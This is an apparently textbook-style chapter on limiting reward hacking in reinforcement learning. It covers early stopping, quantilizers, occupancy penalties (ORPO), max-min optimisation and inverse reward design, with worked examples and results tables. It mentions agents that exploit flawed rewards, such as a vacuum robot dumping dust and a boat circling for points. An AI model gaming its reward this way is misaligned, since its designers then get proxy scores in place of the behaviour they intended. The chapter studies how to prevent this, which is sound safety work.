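A designer who cannot find every flaw in a reward can still limit how far an agent exploits the rest. The designer can stop training early, or start from a policy that people already accept and penalize the agent for behaving very differently from it. Both methods leave the proxy reward unchanged and usually sacrifice some performance.

### Stopping early

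Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as an agent gets better at maximizing a proxy. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure. In a finite environment, these points fill a solid with flat faces, and the corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

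Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. While the point is inside the solid, this also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Once the point reaches a face, it can't keep going straight, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true return.

An invented example with two feature counts, x and y, shows the same effect. The agent has ten hours to divide between them, so x + y is at most 10 and neither can be negative. The proxy weights are (2, 1), the true weights are (1, 2), and the agent starts at (1, 0).

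| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| All ten hours in use | 7 | 3 | 17 | 13 |
| Highest proxy return | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs a number θ, the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. (In a full occupancy space, this means the length of the part of the vector that lies along directions the agent can move in.)

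The sine comes from a worst-case argument. If the agent moves at an angle α to the proxy direction, it could be moving at an angle of up to α + θ to the true direction. The true return is certain to rise only if α + θ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos α > sin θ. The proxy gain per unit of distance is cos α times the length of the proxy vector, so the designer can check this condition without knowing the true reward.

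In the example, the angle between the weights is 36.9 degrees and the proxy vector has length 2.24. The threshold is the sine of the angle, 0.6, times that length, or 1.34. The agent gains 2.24 in proxy return per unit of distance on the way to (7, 3), but only 0.71 per unit after that. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, training stops at (7, 3), with a true return of 13.

The rule is pessimistic, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ could start to fall. If the true weights were (2.2, −0.4), which are also 36.9 degrees from the proxy, training would stop at the same place with a true return of 14.2, although continuing would have raised it to 22. The rule also cannot find good policies away from the training path, such as (0, 10), which would have a return of 20 under the original true weights.

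To measure how often the true reward falls, Karwowski and colleagues built many small environments, including grids, a grid with a cliff, trees and randomly generated transition tables. For each environment, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This figure counts any fall, however small, and nobody designed the proxies for a task, so it is weak evidence of how often a carefully written reward would fail.

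Early stopping prevented the fall in every case, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. In about four fifths of the experiments, the fully trained policy was the best one on the path, so stopping early could only lower the reward. The researchers recommend the method mainly when avoiding a fall is essential.

The designer also has to know θ. If the real angle is larger than the assumed one, the agent may do as badly as one trained without the rule. If the designer sets θ too cautiously, training stops too soon. In large environments, distance is also hard to measure, because the designer has to estimate the occupancy measure from sample episodes, which is slow and noisy.

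In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed limiting optimisation with a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by their score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it takes no action more than ten times as often as the trusted distribution does. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times as large, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. A smaller q makes the quantilizer optimise harder but weakens this guarantee.

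### Defining hacking by a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a trusted policy both to define reward hacking and to prevent it. They argue that designers choose a proxy with some typical range of behaviour in mind. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow as long as people drive more or less normally, but not when a car parks on the on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

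Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking only for proxies that correlate positively with the true reward under a reference policy. An agent hacks such a proxy when it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The correlation, r, is computed over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies. For example, an agent trained on the negative of the true reward will do terribly, but this definition does not count that as hacking.

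Whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy. The vacuum robot that keeps dumping a single unit of dust (true return −65) is hacking its reward compared with the tidy robot (−45), but it is an improvement over an older robot that scores −100, even though it exploits the same flaw in both comparisons.

This correlation compares the proxy and the true reward at single moments, whereas Pan and colleagues' correlation compares them over whole episodes. The two rewards can disagree by any amount in situations that the reference policy never encounters.

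### Deriving the penalty

The definition leads to a bound on how much true reward an agent can lose. To derive it, we first standardise each reward by subtracting its average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation, σ, across the state-action pairs that policy visits. P is the standardised proxy reward and T is the standardised true reward. Under the reference policy, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of P × T is r.

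Now consider the difference D = P − rT. Under the reference policy its mean is 0 and its variance is

1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r²

Let μ be the occupancy measure of the reference policy and ν that of a new policy, each scaled to sum to 1. Because D averages zero under μ, its average under ν is Σ(ν − μ)D. Dividing one factor by √μ, multiplying the other by √μ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

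average of D under ν ≤ √(Σ μD²) × √(Σ (ν − μ)²/μ) = √(1 − r²) × √χ²

The last sum, χ², is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It is zero when the policies visit everything equally often, and it becomes very large if the new policy spends much time where the reference policy rarely goes. The average of D under the new policy is also its gain in P minus r times its gain in T, so

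true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better than the reference under the true reward, whatever that reward is.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise its proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation. λ is zero for a perfect proxy, 0.71σ when r = 0.7, and 0.95σ when r = 0.3. The correlation r is the cosine of an angle between two rewards, weighted by the reference policy's visits, so √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle, the same kind of sine that appears in the stopping rule.

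The bound covers only policies that stay within the state-action pairs the reference policy sometimes visits. If the tidy vacuum robot is the reference policy and never dumps dust, a single dump makes χ² infinite. This rules out the exploit, but also any useful action the tidy robot never takes.

### Why a penalty on actions is weaker

A common alternative, especially for language models, compares only the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, which are much easier to calculate. But in a long task, small changes in the agent's actions can add up to a large change in where it ends up.

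Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance at each step of taking an action that moves it permanently into a bad state, and training raises this to 2 percent. The KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, the usual measure for this kind of penalty, is only about 0.004, but the chance of reaching the bad state within 100 steps rises from 63 to 87 percent. In the glucose simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy but leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

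They also prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1 and almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is an environment where some policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward. The proof uses a trap much like the one above. It doesn't show that action penalties fail in every environment. When a chatbot gives a single response to each prompt, the action and occupancy penalties are the same.

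Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare but extreme departures from the reference policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. If an agent visits some state 100 times as often as the reference policy does, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that ratio, about 4.6, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself.

### Results with the occupancy penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO. It can't compute the occupancy measures exactly, so it trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's state-action pairs from those of the reference policy. The discriminator's output estimates the ratio of how often the two policies visit each pair. ORPO turns this ratio into a penalty, subtracts it from the proxy reward, updates the agent and repeats.

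The researchers used the traffic, COVID and glucose simulations and a version of the tomato gridworld. They reversed Pan and colleagues' glucose rewards, making cost the proxy and the patient's health the true reward. Their reference policies for the three simulations imitated, respectively, a standard model of human driving, a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies, and an existing insulin controller. For the gridworld, they trained a policy on the true reward and made it act at random 10 percent of the time.

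The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better throughout.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Best action penalty | Chi-squared occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
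| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone always produced a worse policy than the reference policy. Adding the occupancy penalty produced a better one. In traffic and glucose, it achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. Action penalties worked nearly as well in traffic, but they barely improved on the reference policy in the COVID simulation and did slightly worse than it in glucose. In the tomato world, the occupancy penalty did better than training on the true reward, probably because training on the true reward had not found the best policy.

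In the COVID experiment, the occupancy penalty closed only about 11 percent of the gap between the reference policy and the agent trained on the true reward, so the result is much less impressive than a comparison with the proxy-only figure suggests. A penalty based on states alone did a little better but still left most of the gap.

A designer without the true reward could not have picked the penalty strengths this way, and a bad choice can remove most of the penalty's benefit. In traffic, halving the best strength left the median almost unchanged, at −1.35 thousand, but the results varied enormously between runs. Halving it again lowered the median to −54 thousand, nearly as bad as having no penalty. Chi-squared worked over a wider range of strengths than the alternatives, but the designer would still have to find that range.

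### Training for the worst case

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng at Tulane University, starts from the same definition but asks for more. Its max-min method considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and looks for the policy whose lowest return across all of them is as high as possible. (A method in the next section also plans for the worst case, but over rewards inferred from the designer's choice of proxy.)

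The paper solves the inner problem, finding the worst reward for a given policy, with Lagrange multipliers. There is also a shorter route. Any standardised true reward with correlation r can be written as

T = rP + √(1 − r²) × W

where W has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P under the reference policy. Let g be the new policy's gain in P. The total change in visits has size √χ², and the part of it that lies along P has size g. By Pythagoras's theorem, the rest has size √(χ² − g²). In the worst case W points directly against this remainder, so

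true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

This is the paper's Theorem 1, with the true reward's standard deviation set to 1. Like the earlier bound, it applies only to states the reference policy sometimes visits.

One example is a task with a single choice between options A, B and C, where r is 0.7. The reference policy chooses A and B 49 percent of the time each and C 2 percent of the time. The raw proxy rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3. The proxy's mean under the reference policy is 0.49 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.55, and its standard deviation is 0.606.

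For a policy that always picks C, g = (3 − 0.55)/0.606 = 4.04 and χ² = 1/0.02 − 1 = 49. The bound is

0.7 × 4.04 − 0.714 × √(49 − 16.33) = 2.83 − 4.08 = −1.25

For a policy that always picks B, g = 0.74 and χ² = 1/0.49 − 1 = 1.04. The bound is

0.7 × 0.74 − 0.714 × √(1.04 − 0.55) = 0.52 − 0.50 = +0.02

Option C has by far the highest proxy reward, but the reference policy has chosen it so rarely that the correlation is little guide to its true value. An agent that always picks C could end up 1.25 standard deviations worse than the reference policy, while one that always picks B can't do worse but may gain almost nothing.

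With only three options, exactly two standardised true rewards fit the assumptions, so it is possible to list them:

| Option | Reference policy's share | Proxy, standardised | True reward if C is bad | True reward if C is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | −0.91 | −0.97 | −0.30 |
| B | 49% | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| C | 2% | 4.04 | −1.25 | 6.91 |

The best max-min policy picks C about 11 percent of the time and B otherwise, which gains 0.77 under either true reward. With the same r, the policy that optimizes the ORPO objective would pick C about 15 percent of the time, for a gain of at least 0.67. Both policies pick C more often than the reference policy does.

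The same formula shows how hard a quantilizer can safely optimise. If the proxy is normally distributed under the reference policy and r is 0.7, picking at random from the top half is guaranteed to raise the true reward by at least 0.13. Picking from the top tenth gives a higher average proxy reward, but the true reward could fall by as much as 0.51.

### Rewards built from known features

The max-min method may be too cautious, because many of the rewards it guards against are absurd, such as one that penalises a particular road position for no reason. The linear version considers only rewards of the form w·φ, where the designer supplies the features φ and the weights w are unknown but non-negative. During training, the algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the current policy does worst and improves the policy against them.

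The researchers tested the general method on the four simulations above and on a language model trained from human preferences. They used the linear version only in the traffic and COVID simulations. The glucose and language-model rewards had one feature each, so they had no relative weights to be uncertain about, and the tomato reward was hard to express as a clean list of features.

They also reran ORPO and added a variant that trains the discriminator for longer. This table gives the average true reward in each environment's own units:

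| Environment | r used by max-min | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, longer discriminator training | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| COVID | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

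ORPO earned the highest true reward in three of the five environments, but it had an advantage because its tuning used the true reward. In the COVID simulation, it earned less than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under the definition both papers use. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported an improvement in the same simulation, so the method's success there seems to depend on details of the training.

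Max-min optimizes a policy's worst case rather than its score on one particular reward. The researchers calculated three worst cases for each policy in the traffic and COVID environments: over every reward with the chosen correlation, over weighted sums of the proxy's features, and over weighted sums of the true reward's features. The figures are in standard deviations, and the reference policy would score 0 in every column.

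| Simulation and method | Any reward | Proxy's features | True reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, ORPO | −19,600 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Traffic, max-min | −268 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic, linear max-min | −11,900 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| COVID, ORPO | −5.3 million | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| COVID, max-min | −63 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| COVID, linear max-min | −680,000 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

The linear version is the only method with a positive worst case. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features and has the assumed correlation with the proxy, the linear version's policy is guaranteed to beat the reference policy in both simulations. This is the paper's most useful result for someone who writes rewards by hand, because they can list the features without having to trust their own weights.

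The guarantee does not hold when the true reward depends on features missing from the list. In traffic, the proxy's features were speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, but the true reward used commute time in place of speed. In COVID, the true reward also included political cost. When the true reward could include these missing features, the linear version's worst case fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in traffic and from 0.65 to −0.17 in COVID. The general method's worst case was unchanged to two decimal places. It was therefore better than the linear version's in traffic, but still much worse in COVID.

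These are worst cases. Under the actual true reward, the linear version did better than the general method in both simulations, even though its feature list was wrong in both. A slightly incomplete list may therefore do little harm in practice, but two simulations are far too few to rely on this.

The first column is a reason for caution about the general method's guarantee. Max-min's worst case of −268 is far better than ORPO's −19,600, but the unchanged reference policy would score 0. Training therefore fell far short of the best solution to its own objective, and Theorem 1 does not guarantee that the resulting policy is an improvement. The evidence of improvement comes from measuring the true reward after training.

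The worst-case weights can help a designer inspect a reward. In the COVID environment, once political cost was included as a feature, the linear version gave it a weight of 0.97, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. This would tell a designer to check how the policy affects political cost. But if political cost had been left out, the designer could not have learned from the calculation that it was missing.

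### Choosing r

Every method in this section assumes that the designer knows roughly how far the proxy is from the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose r. The researchers trained policies with several values of r and chose among them by worst-case return, which can be calculated without the true reward.

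Each value of r defines a different set of possible rewards, so the worst cases are not directly comparable. The same traffic policy, trained with r = 0.3, has a worst case of −2,795 if the real correlation is 0.1, −268 if it is 0.3 and −22 if it is 0.9. The paper also says it is unclear which of these worst cases is the meaningful one.

The choice of r made a large difference to the true reward. In traffic, where the reference policy scored −1,004, max-min scored −750 with r = 0.3 and −733 with r = 0.4. With r = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, it did worse than the reference policy, scoring between −1,034 and −1,428. In the tomato world, max-min beat the reference policy's 5.96 with r from 0.2 to 0.6, but scored about 1 or less with r = 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

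Setting r too low should be safe in theory, because the guarantee for a policy with a positive proxy gain only improves if the real correlation is higher than assumed. The failures at 0.1 therefore probably come from the training procedure rather than the theorem. The researchers suggest starting with a moderate value, and 0.3 to 0.4 worked in both of these environments, but a designer would not have known that without the true reward.

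One way to estimate r is to have experts score a random sample of the reference policy's state-action pairs. But if 100 scored pairs give a correlation of 0.7, the real value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.79. In the three-option example, an r of 0.58 lowers the guarantee for always picking B from +0.02 to −0.14, while the mixture of B and C still guarantees a gain of 0.64. People also find it difficult to score single moments, as the Hungry Thirsty experiment showed.

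### Poor reference policies and rare states

A weak reference policy limits what the agent can learn. If improving requires actions the reference policy never takes, the bound gives no support for taking them. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any r there are environments where a better policy exists within the reference policy's range, yet no policy makes their lower bound positive. The penalty would then prevent hacking without guaranteeing a way to improve. But if the reference policy is already close to the best possible, a policy with a positive bound will be too.

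The designer could use a more varied reference policy, for example by combining several human strategies. This would allow the agent a wider range of behaviour, but each added behaviour has to be acceptable, and the proxy has to correlate with the true reward across the whole mixture. If the reference policy occasionally exploits a flaw, the agent's penalty for exploiting it is also smaller.

The ratio of visits is hardest to estimate in rare states, where the penalty matters most. If the reference policy visits a state once in 10,000 steps, a sample of 5,000 steps will probably miss it. The estimate also improves slowly with more data. The error bound proved in the Tulane paper shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

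In the original version of ORPO, the discriminator received only a few updates per round and did not learn these ratios well. In the tomato world, the agent spent about 25 of every 100,000 steps in state-action pairs that the reference policy had not visited. Training the discriminator for longer reduced this to about 3, and max-min reduced it to 1. Even a high correlation does not limit how low the true reward can be in such pairs. If one of these steps causes a crash, 1 in 100,000 may still be too many.

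In the COVID and glucose simulations, the discriminator found no unvisited pairs for any of the policies, but the researchers suspect that it may have failed to detect them. A low occupancy penalty may only mean that the discriminator missed something, so a designer who relies on the penalty should also keep a separate log of unfamiliar states or block the worst actions in software.

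## Treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

A designer usually tests a reward in a few environments and then uses the agent in others. The reward's weights may work well in those tests and still be arbitrary for anything the tests left out. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It works out which other rewards would have passed the same tests, and plans cautiously where those rewards differ.

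The max-min method in the previous section also plans for the worst case, but it considers every reward with an assumed correlation with the proxy. Here the set of possible rewards comes from a model of how the designer chose the proxy.

### Inferring the true weights

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in the training environment. The agent proceeds in three steps:

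1. It plans in the training environment with the proxy weights w̃ and records the resulting feature counts, μ̃.
2. For each candidate w for the true weights, it calculates how likely the designer would have been to write w̃ if w were correct.
3. It multiplies this likelihood by the candidate's prior probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the posterior, the agent's updated belief about the true weights.

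The likelihood in the second step is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·μ̃) / Z(w)

The number β is the designer's assumed reliability. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at large β she almost always picks one of the best. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·μ) over every proxy she could have written, where μ is the feature counts that proxy would produce.

In an invented example, the training map offers a route across 8 dirt cells and another across 4 grass cells. Half of the possible proxies lead to each route, and the designer writes one that leads across the dirt. With β = 1, three candidates for the true weights compare as follows:

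| Candidate true weights | True return, dirt route | True return, grass route | Chance of a proxy that leads across the dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt −1, grass −3 | −8 | −12 | 98% |
| Dirt −1, grass −1 | −8 | −4 | 2% |
| Dirt 0, grass 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The proxy is strong evidence for the first candidate over the second. Without Z(w), the third candidate would look best, because exp(0) is far larger than exp(−8). Dividing by Z(w) corrects for this, so giving every route a high return does not help a candidate.

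Adding a lava weight of −10 or +10 to any row would change none of these numbers, since neither route crosses lava. The proxy is therefore no evidence of how the designer values lava, even if the designer wrote a lava weight of 0, so the agent keeps its prior belief.

Z(w) is hard to compute because there are usually infinitely many possible proxies, and finding the feature counts for each one means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first samples a limited number of weight vectors, plans with each, and adds up the resulting terms. The researchers found that it helped to include the candidate w among the samples. (Their printed formula leaves the exponential out of that extra term, presumably by mistake.)

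The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with an integral over all trajectories ξ in the training environment:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The calculation is the same as if the agent had watched β demonstrations with feature counts μ̃, so trusting the designer more has the same effect as watching more demonstrations.

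### Why the agent plans for the worst case

Suppose the agent has inferred a weight of −1 per dirt cell but has no evidence about lava, so it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. A short path crosses 4 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, and a long path crosses 8 dirt cells.

| Lava weight | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
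| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

An agent that takes the lava weight to be 0 chooses the short path. An agent that infers a distribution over the weights and maximises the average return does the same. Because the return is linear in the weights, averaging over the possible weights is the same as planning with their mean, which is also 0 here, so the spread of the distribution has no effect. An agent that plans for the worst case takes the long path.

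How long a detour the agent will accept to avoid lava depends on the prior. If the lava-free path had 15 dirt cells, its return would be −15, which is lower than the −14 for crossing the lava, so the agent would cross. If the prior allowed a lava weight of −100, the agent would accept a detour of up to 103 dirt cells.

The result also depends on which outcome is assigned a value of zero. This makes no difference when an agent maximises the average, but it can reverse a worst-case choice. In the example, the agent could measure the long path relative to the short one. The long path is then better by 6 if lava is bad, but worse by 4 or 14 otherwise. Its worst case is −14, compared with 0 for the short path, so the agent walks into the lava. If the agent instead measures the short path relative to the long one, the short path's worst case is −6, compared with 0 for the long path, so the agent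 stays on the dirt.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points: the starting state, the average feature counts from training, and a value based on all the trajectories available. The training counts worked best in their maps, probably because the test maps offered routes similar to those in training. The researchers expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

The agent could evaluate a whole trajectory with one worst-case weight vector or pick a new one at each step. Picking at each step is more pessimistic, but it was substantially more robust because the agent has only a limited sample of possible weights. With a single vector, the agent can detect every danger on a path only if one sample gives bad weights to all the dangerous terrains at once. With a new vector at each step, it only needs each dangerous terrain to have a bad weight in some sample.

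### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a grid where a robot crosses dirt, grass and sometimes lava to reach a target. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava, in four versions of the problem:

| Version | What the robot senses | What goes wrong in the test |
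|---|---|---|
| Side effect | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | The designer had no reason to set the lava weight correctly |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target | Lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | The reward gives lava an arbitrary value |
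| Classifier features | The same 50 numbers, sorted into dirt, grass or target | The classifier has to give lava one of the three familiar labels |

In the reward-hacking version, the two sensors always agree during training. A proxy could put all the weight for reaching a target on one sensor, put it all on the other, or split it between them, and the robot would behave the same way. In the test, a real target is worth the same under all these proxies because both sensors detect it. A lava cell is worth as much as a target under some proxies and only as much as grass under others. The worst-case planner therefore goes to the real target, while a robot that takes the proxy literally may go to the lava if it is closer.

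The 50-number versions are more realistic because the designer has forgotten that lava exists. Each terrain produces its own random pattern of numbers. For the raw-observation version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Many other weights would have led to similar behaviour in training, and some of them give lava a low reward, so the cautious planner avoids lava even though it has no lava feature.

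Inverse reward design led to fewer lava entries than taking the proxy literally, with similar results for raw observations and simple indicators. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the fractions as bars and don't give exact numbers in the text. Classifier features were much harder for every method. A path through several lava cells has a good chance of including one that the classifier labels as a target. The inference also works less well because the classifier reduces each cell to a familiar label, discarding some of the information that made lava look different.

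No person wrote a reward in these experiments. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the two simpler versions and set the values themselves in the other two.

### What the inference cannot correct

An agent that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good. If the strange terrain in the example were worth +10, the cautious agent would earn −8 by walking around it instead of 6 by crossing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a giant pot of gold. The test maps contained no beneficial new terrain, so counting lava entries couldn't measure this drawback.

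The candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. The researchers point out that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no weighted sum of them would express which terrains are good. The agent would then choose among rewards that were all wrong.

A more basic limitation is that the proxy has to work in the training environment. The CoastRunners boat was already circling in training, so the inference would treat circling as evidence of what the designer wanted. Inverse reward design can help when a flaw has no effect until after the designer's tests, but not when the agent already exploits it in training. To use it for the vacuum robot, the designer would need a test environment in which dumping dust was impossible.

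The likelihood also treats a designer's mistakes as random. But in the Hungry Thirsty experiment, most participants made the same mistake of scoring each state by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study such systematic errors and to test their model with people.

### Asking the designer to compare rewards

An agent that is uncertain about the reward can ask about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight in its training set, which costs $7 and is nonstop. The program had never wrongly picked an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and it later buys one.

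The program can't tell from her favourite flight what she thinks of overnight flights, so it offers her two deliberately incomplete rewards that both ignore stops. With the first, it would pick an overnight flight for $6, and with the second, a daytime flight for $8. She chooses the second reward, even though neither flight is her favourite. If the flights are otherwise alike, the program learns that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

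The program chooses each question to maximise the information it expects to gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known

Subtracting the second term rules out questions whose answers are unpredictable only because Alice would find it hard to choose. A choice between two rewards yields at most one bit, so distinguishing a million possible rewards takes at least 20 such questions, even if she never makes a mistake. With five options per question, the minimum is 9. Small sets of options also make Z(w) easy to compute, because the sum includes only the rewards she could have chosen.

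The program can also ask a feature query, in which it fixes most of the weights and Alice sets one or a few others, for instance with sliders. This should be easier than comparing two rewards that differ in many ways.

Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of question on flight selection and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects, some of which the agent should approach and others avoid. The agent learned from up to 20 answers about one training environment and then acted in 100 new ones. They measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Small, randomly chosen questions led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Choosing the questions for their information gain reduced regret substantially further.

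A simulated designer gave all the answers, following the same likelihood that the agent used for inference. This is a favourable test, because real people may make mistakes that the likelihood doesn't account for. The researchers also assumed that answers stay equally accurate as the number of options grows, an assumption they call unrealistic.

One experiment shows the danger of considering too limited a set of candidate reward functions. The true reward included interactions between features, but the agent considered only weighted sums of them. It became confident and still had high regret. When the agent allowed for interactions, it could infer them even though every question was about a simple weighted sum.

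Asking questions helps with features that appear in training but never affect the best choice, like the overnight flights. It doesn't help with lava, because no behaviour in a lava-free map depends on the lava weight. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new training environments to cover such features, but someone would still have to think of including lava.

### Writing a separate reward for each environment

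Designers often find that a change to the reward that fixes the agent's behavior in one environment breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a different reward for each environment. They then infer one set of true weights that explains all of these rewards by multiplying the likelihoods from the separate environments.

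Suppose that dirt costs 1 per cell and the designer has to set the cost of grass. On the first map, the robot should cross one grass cell because the detour is 4 dirt cells. On the second, it should take a detour of 2 dirt cells to avoid one grass cell. The designer sets a grass cost of 1 for the first map and 10 for the second. Each cost works on its own map but fails on the other, and their average, 5.5, fails on the first. The first map implies that the true cost is below 4, and the second implies that it is above 2. The inference combines these limits, and any cost between 2 and 4 works on both maps.

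Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to set weights for five grid maps. Another 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. The arm's reward had four features: its distances from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Everyone used both methods, writing a separate reward for each environment and a single reward that covered all of them.

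Averaged over the two studies, separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Participants also rated the process as easier. Separate rewards still did better when the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single reward, so the improvement did not come only from the inference.

Three further studies with 80 people each tested when the method helps. The average savings were smaller in these studies, with time reduced by 25.7 percent and regret by 43.6 percent. Separate rewards helped most clearly when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains, either method was easy, and with all five, each map was about as hard as the whole problem. The time saved was significant with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

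This is the best evidence from people for any method in this section, but the participants had an easier task than a real designer, who has to decide what good behaviour looks like. They could see the path the robot was supposed to take and only had to find weights that produced it. The final agent also planned with the average of the inferred weights, so the studies did not test worst-case planning.

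### Noticing that no feature fits

All these methods look for the best candidate reward, even if every candidate is bad. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues made a robot estimate whether any of its candidates explains what a person is doing.

The likelihood is similar to the one above, but β now measures how closely a person's movements fit a candidate reward. The robot infers β along with the weights rather than using a value fixed in advance. If β is low for every set of weights, the person is probably responding to something that the features don't capture.

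When a person pushes the robot's arm, the robot calculates how the push changes each known feature. It then finds the smallest push that would have had the same effect. The estimate is

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on the person's effort. Take k = 7, for an arm with seven joints, and λ = 1. If a push has size 3 and the smallest equivalent has size 2.9, β is about 5.9, so the known features explain the push well. If a push of size 1 would have been enough, β falls to 0.44. The person has put a lot of effort into something that the robot can't measure.

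The robot then adjusts its weights in proportion to the probability that its features explain the push. In one example, the robot's only relevant feature was its distance from the table, but the person was trying to keep a coffee cup upright. A standard learner treated the pushes as evidence about the table and moved erratically. The new method produced a low β and left the table weight almost unchanged. The robot therefore avoided learning a false preference about the table, although it still did not learn that the cup should stay upright.

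Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When people steered around the laptop and the robot had a feature for distance from the laptop, the inference gave high confidence to the correct weights. Combining all the demonstrations lowered β slightly because some were imperfect.

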